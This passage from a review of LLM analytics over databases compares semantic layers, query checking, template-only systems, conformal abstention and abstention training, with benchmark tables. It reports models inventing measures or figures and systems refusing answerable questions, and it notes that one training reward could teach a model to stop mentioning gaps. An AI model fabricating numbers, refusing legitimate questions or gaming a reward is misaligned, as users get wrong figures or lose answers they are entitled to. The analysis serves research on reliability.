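| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 68.7 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 23.2 |

The document was short, although its reported length of 8,969 characters is closer to 9 KB than the 4 KB the paper gives. Adding the document made far more difference than switching models. Many of the errors it prevented came from conventions that no schema shows. For example, one table recorded the stock on hand every day, and models without the document often added up the daily figures, making the total about a thousand times too large.

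Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers, and Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* presents written definitions as "the structural fix" for wrong numbers. The test design is sound, since only the document changed between the two conditions, and the company has released its code and data. But the analyst who wrote the document already knew the dataset, and the paper acknowledges that a document written by someone who hadn't seen the benchmark might have helped less.

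Higher accuracy also does not mean more refusals, because every question had a reference query and declining earned no marks. The document improved scores by supplying formulas and conventions that made more questions answerable. In the schema-only condition, some questions could not be answered from what the models had, and a grounded refusal would have been the best reply. The paper does not count how many wrong answers came without any sign of trouble. If the clinics write down that "efficiency" means visits per patient, a model can correctly report 1.5 for North, but the same document will not stop it from inventing a waiting time.

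### Checking the query against the definitions

*GROUND* describes a system that adds enforcement:

1. The model receives the question, the approved measures with their formulas, the permitted ways of joining tables, and a rule about which rows this user may see.
2. It returns either SQL or a typed refusal. The four types are a request for clarification and three rejections, for an undefined measure, an unknown table or measure, and an unsupported way of breaking down the result.
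3. A program checks the SQL before it runs. The columns must exist, the formula must match the approved one, and the query must include the required filters and the user's access rule.
4. If a check fails, the program sends the list of faults to the model, which can correct the query or decline. It gets up to three revisions.

The type of refusal tells the user whether to rephrase the question or ask someone to define the measure.

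The first test used 100 questions about invented car dealerships, only 18 of which the system should have declined. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 16 of the 18 correctly when it had only the schema. Adding the definitions left the count at 16, and adding enforcement to make the full system raised it to 17. In the remaining case, the full system declined but chose the wrong type of refusal. In a fourth arrangement, the model saw only the parts of the schema that a keyword search had retrieved. It handled 13 of the 18 correctly and also rejected some answerable questions because the search had missed the columns they needed.

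The full system refused none of the 82 answerable questions, but it used five times as many tokens as the schema-only version. Most of the extra tokens came from sending the whole semantic layer with each question. Only nine of the 82 questions needed a revision.

A harder test had 40 questions about real complaints to the US vehicle-safety regulator. Sixteen asked for plausible measures, such as an "injury rate" or a "complaint severity index", that were neither approved nor listed as undefined in the semantic layer. The table compares the average for two arrangements without definitions to the full system's average over three runs. All figures are percentages.

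| Model | Questions with an invented or altered measure | Correct response when it should decline | Queries that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 → 7.5 | 76 → 86 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59 → 4 | 64 → 84 | 95 → 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 → 1 | 50 → 83 | 87 → 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 → 4 | 12 → 71 | 95 → 63 |

The drop from 48–70% to 1–7.5% overstates the effect on undefined quantities. The test penalized models for any departure from the approved formulas, even when they had no definitions and so had never seen those formulas. Even without definitions, Claude Opus 4.8 responded correctly to 76% of the questions it should have declined, so most of the questions behind its 55% must have had an approved answer. The middle column is a better guide and shows a modest gain for the strongest model and a large one for the weakest.

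The last column suggests a drawback for GPT-5.2 and Llama, but the paper does not break down the lost queries into false refusals and faulty SQL. It reports that the share of correct results barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell from 32% to 25% for Llama. The prompt, at about 10,000 tokens, may have been too long for Llama to handle well.

The system also guarantees less than the term "enforcement" suggests. No model omitted a required filter or an access rule in any run, because the program would have caught it. However, the evaluation reused the program's checks, so both would miss the same faults. The semantic layer can list a measure as undefined, as it does for customer lifetime value with the note "Do not invent a formula." But if a measure is listed as neither defined nor undefined, the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt to decline, and nothing forces the model to follow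 it.

### When "undefined" means "not approved"

That gap affected Claude Opus 4.8 when a question asked for a "year-over-year change". The expected reply was a refusal, but in all three runs the model wrote a formula that compared each year with the one before. *GROUND* presents this as the failure the system is meant to prevent.

A good objection to that verdict is that a database with complete complaint counts for two years defines the change between them. With 200 complaints in one year and 250 in the next, the change is 50, or 25%. The reply should make clear whether it gives the absolute or the percentage change, but neither number is invented, even though the measure lacked approval.

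Of the other two examples, the injury rate is ambiguous. It could mean injuries per complaint, which complaint records might support, or injuries per vehicle on the road, which they would not. A severity index has no natural formula, because somebody has to decide how a broken bone compares with a failed brake light. The 16 questions therefore included some quantities with no agreed formula and at least one that ordinary arithmetic defines, so a model that declined them all would have made some false refusals.

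An organisation may still have good reasons to require approval for its measures. If someone asks in July how complaints have changed since last year, comparing seven months with twelve would show a fall that has not happened. An approved measure would specify how to treat the unfinished year. In effect, the organisation applies a closed-world assumption, treating any measure missing from the approved list as nonexistent for reporting purposes.

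The wording of the refusal should reflect that rule. A model can truthfully say "There is no approved measure of year-over-year change," and the user then knows whom to ask. It would be false to say "The data do not contain this." Where the rule is less strict, a model could report the 25%, show both counts and state that the formula is not official.

### Allowing only prepared questions

Wu proposes a stricter arrangement in *Never the Number*, based on a system that answered questions from retail sales staff for about two years. A language model may help work out which question the user means, but it never writes the query or the figure. People who know the data prepare templates with blanks for details such as the product, the city and the date. For each template, they record which table to use and how to calculate the answer.

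When a user types a request, the system fills in as many blanks as it can and then does one of four things:

- If the request matches a template, it restates the question in ordinary words and asks the user to confirm it. A fixed program then builds the query.
- If details are missing, it asks for them.
- If the details conflict, it points out the conflict.
- If it cannot reach a match, it lists the closest questions that it can answer.

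Suppose the clinics had templates for visits and referrals but none for waiting times. The language model might still mistake a question about the average wait for one about the average number of visits. The user would then see "Do you want the average number of visits per clinic?" before any figure, and could say no.

Wu calls it structural abstention when a system declines because it has no way to express the request. In statistical abstention, the system produces a candidate answer and then estimates whether it is reliable enough to show. Structural abstention needs no such estimate, so an overconfident model cannot defeat it.

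Its guarantee covers where a figure comes from but not whether the figure is correct. Users may confirm a question without reading it carefully, and a template may contain the wrong calculation. For example, a template that used SQL's sum for the total of distinct patients would still return the impossible 140, even without a language model.

Wu's main example resembles the overlap between North's and South's patients. A user asks for sales at premium-tier and standard authorised stores in one city, and some stores belong to both classes. Adding the two totals would count those stores' sales twice, so the system asks the user to choose one class. This prevents a wrong total, but the quantity may still be defined. If the records identify individual stores, the data define the sales of all stores in at least one of the classes, and the request is instead ambiguous or outside the templates.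 A system that accepted only one class at a time would also reject two classes with no stores in common, where adding the totals would be correct.

The main drawback is this kind of lost coverage. People also had to write the retail system's few thousand templates by hand. Wu recommends the approach only where users cannot check the query, the same kinds of question recur, and wrong answers are worse than refusals. An analyst who is exploring an anomaly and can read SQL would do better with a model that writes queries freely.

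No published figures show how large the loss was. Wu deliberately leaves out accuracy and usage data, and the team never recorded how often the system answered, asked for details or declined. No one has tested the central claim, that users are better off with visible refusals than fluent wrong answers, by measuring how many errors users notice. By the end of the project, the team was moving to a system in which a model wrote the SQL itself.

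Semantic layers written as code work much like templates, and their vendors have published some results. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared the layer sold by their employer, dbt Labs, with models that write SQL directly, and concluded that the two "fail in very different ways". According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, failures with the layer were typically refusals, while failures with direct SQL were wrong numbers presented with confidence.

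Some of the refusals were unjustified. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* has 11 questions with known answers, and three of them require links between tables that the layer cannot express without extra work. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* reports that the layer scored zero on those three in every year and with every model. A system that declined them would have a false-refusal rate of 27%. After the company modelled the missing links, GPT-5.3-Codex answered 100% of the questions correctly through the layer and 84.1% when it wrote SQL directly. Extra preparation can therefore allow the layer to answer questions it previously could not, at least when somebody has anticipated them.

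A structural refusal may also leave the user unsure what is wrong. "I can't answer that" could mean that the clinics never recorded waiting times or that nobody has written a template for them. To give a grounded refusal, the system would need a separate record of what the database lacks.

Wu suggests using the templates for prepared questions and a model for the rest, with a confidence test on the model's answers. Users would then get figures with two levels of reliability from one system, and the interface would have to show which level each figure has.

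### Capping the rate of wrong answers

Conformal abstention is a form of statistical abstention that comes with a guarantee. The developer collects n questions, runs the system on them and marks each answer right or wrong. Let w(λ) be the number of questions that the system would answer wrongly if it answered only when its confidence was at least λ. The developer then picks the lowest threshold λ that satisfies

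(w(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers. With 254 questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold can let through at most 24 wrong answers. If later questions come from the same source as the first 254, the probability that a new question receives a wrong answer is at most 10%. If users start to ask about a different database, the guarantee lapses.

The 10% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only half of all questions, up to 20% of the answers users see could be wrong.

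In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) examined the marking that the guarantee depends on. They tested four specialist SQL models on 508 questions. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and its confidence was the share of those queries that returned the most common result.

Developers usually mark a query as right if its result matches that of a reference query on one database, but different queries can return the same result by coincidence. On the clinic table, a query that counts clinics with at least 100 visits and one that counts clinics with at least ten referrals both return 1. The reference query can also be wrong. One in the test searched for a student named "timmothy ward" in lower case and found nobody because the database capitalised the name, so a model that returned the student's correct phone number would have been marked wrong.

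With the error rate limited to 10%, the rate by the usual marks was just under 10%. Two SQL experts judged two models' answers without seeing those marks, and by their verdicts the rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. The mathematics was sound, but it limited only how often the answers disagreed with the answer key, and the key was flawed. A stricter automatic check, which compares queries on many databases, put the rates at 13.0% and 20.3%, so it was too lenient on the first model and too harsh on the second. Using the stricter check throughout also reduced the share of questions that three of the four models answered by 14 to 17 percentage points.

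Liu and colleagues also cite a minimum price for such guarantees. If a model would get a share μ of questions wrong, and μ is above α, it has to decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time and a limit of 10%, that is 22%. This is the share it would need to decline if it withheld only wrong answers and 10% of the answers it still gave were wrong. A model that cannot pick out its errors so precisely has to decline more.

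All 508 questions had a reference query, so the study does not test undefined quantities. A developer could add some to the marked set and count any number given for them as wrong, but the confidence score would not filter out errors the model makes consistently. Suppose 15% of the questions resemble "How many new patients did North have?" and the model counts distinct patients instead in all 50 of its queries. Its confidence is then 100%, so those answers pass every threshold and the error rate cannot fall below 15%. The system could meet a 10% limit only by declining every question, which would satisfy the guarantee but make the system useless.

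Although every question in the study had an answer, a 5% ceiling on errors also forced all four models to decline everything when Liu and colleagues applied the stricter marks but grouped queries by their results on one database. When they also grouped queries by their results on many databases, three of the models could answer 56% to 63% of the questions under the same ceiling, because queries that had agreed by coincidence no longer did. Using many databases would not help with new patients at North, where all 50 queries make the same substitution.

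### Training models to stop at a gap

A model that stopped when it noticed a gap would not need a better confidence score. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that small reasoning models usually mentioned missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. Some estimated the missing figure, for example by assuming a common number of students for a campus.

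The researchers trained four such models with a reward that penalises carrying on:

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here, a is 1 if the model answers correctly or abstains when it should, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences. Another language model identifies sentence k, the first to mention that information is missing. If no sentence mentions this, the last term is zero.

Consider a question that lacks a necessary number. The rewards for four possible responses are as follows.

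| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 5, stops after sentence 6 and abstains | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and abstains | 0.63 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and invents a number | 0.13 |
| Never mentions the gap and invents a number | 0.50 |

The reward strongly discourages a model from answering after it has noticed a gap, which is the failure that Gu and colleagues documented. But an invented number is penalized less if the reasoning never mentions the gap, so the reward could in principle lead a model to stop mentioning gaps. The researchers saw little sign of this. The models mostly shortened their reasoning, and they mentioned missing information at about the same point as before, or earlier.

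The paper's abstract reports an average gain in abstention of 14.7%. The results section gives 17.5 percentage points, perhaps because that figure is an average over all three rewards tested. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

On school mathematics problems, some with a necessary number removed, models trained with a plain reward that gave credit only for correct answers and correct abstentions abstained on an average of 70.9% of the unanswerable problems and solved 76.1% of the others. Models trained with the efficiency reward abstained on 69.0% and solved 72.9%. The efficiency term mainly saved computation, and the comparison does not support the title, which credits efficient reasoning for the improvement in abstention. Most of that improvement probably came from practice on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60%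 of the training set, as in the earlier finetuning experiment by Shi, Zhao and Song.

False refusals remained common. In a separate comparison on one Qwen model, the trained version abstained on 18.4% of the questions it should have answered. The probe-based intervention, which interrupts reasoning when hidden states suggest a flaw, abstained on 33.3%. In its original test, that intervention had reduced accuracy on sound mathematics problems only slightly, so the loss evidently depends on the questions and the model.

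The results may not transfer well to tables. The models had only four to eight billion parameters, none of the tasks involved a spreadsheet or database, and every prompt warned that information might be missing. As in *AbstentionBench*, the judge also counted caveats as abstentions, so some of the answers behind the improvement may still contain invented numbers.

### What each remedy catches

The remedies act at different points, so they can catch different types of undefined quantity. The table is a judgement based on how each remedy works, because the studies tested few of these cases directly.

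| Undefined quantity | Definitions in the prompt | Checks on the query | Templates | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average waiting time (missing field) | Make the gap easier to see | Block invented columns, but may pass a substitute | Decline | Fails if the model always picks the same substitute |
| Distinct patients at East (missing value) | Help only if they say what a blank means | Pass the query | Answer, perhaps with a null | Fails if all the queries agree |
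| Visits at North (conflicting rows) | Help only if they say which row counts | Pass the query | Answer | Fails if all the queries agree |
| South's completion rate (0/0) | Help only if they say what to report | Pass the query | Answer, perhaps with an error or null | Fails if all the queries agree |
| Distinct patients across North and South (overlap) | Help if they say that the counts cannot be added | Block the sum if a rule forbids it | Decline, unless someone wrote a faulty template | Fails if the model always adds the counts |
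| Efficiency score (unset formula) | Supply the formula or list it as undefined | Block listed names only | Decline | Works only if the model's formulas vary |

Training can in principle help with every row, but not if the model receives only the schema, which does not include East's blank or South's zero.

Definitions, query checks and templates deal with the meaning of a request before the query runs, so they work best for missing fields and unset formulas. They do little about faults in the data. In an early version of *GROUND*'s system, a query for the fourth quarter of 2025 passed every check but returned nothing, because it searched for "Q4 2025" in a column that stored "2025-Q4". A query for South's completion rate would pass the same checks.

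A program could catch many such faults by inspecting the data that a query uses. For the total number of distinct patients, for example, the query could also count the blanks:

```sql
SELECT SUM(distinct_patients) AS total,
       COUNT(*) - COUNT(distinct_patients) AS blanks
FROM clinics;
-- total: 140, blanks: 1
```

If the second number is above zero, the program can withhold the total and report that one clinic has no figure. It can also check for a zero in a denominator, or for two rows where the conventions allow one. None of these checks depends on the model's judgement. *GROUND* checks the query, not its result, so its tests do not show how often checking the result would help.

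Simple rules of this kind would also cause false refusals. East's blank leaves the total undefined, but the number of clinics with at least 70 distinct patients is still defined. A program that declined whenever it encountered a blank would refuse to give either number. To avoid this, it would have to check whether different ways of filling the blank change the result, as the definition by V requires. This check is easy for a single count with a known upper limit and much harder for a long query over many incomplete columns.

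A program needs a written rule to account for patients whom North and South may share, because the table has no blank, zero or duplicate that would reveal the overlap. The document in the benchmark by Rumiantsau and Fokeev included a similar rule against adding stock counts from different days. *GROUND*'s program enforces a rule that queries count distinct repair orders instead of the lines on each order. A semantic layer for the clinics could state that their patient counts must not be added, and a program could then reject the sum of 140. The program could also return the range from 80 to 140 if someone had written the formula for it.
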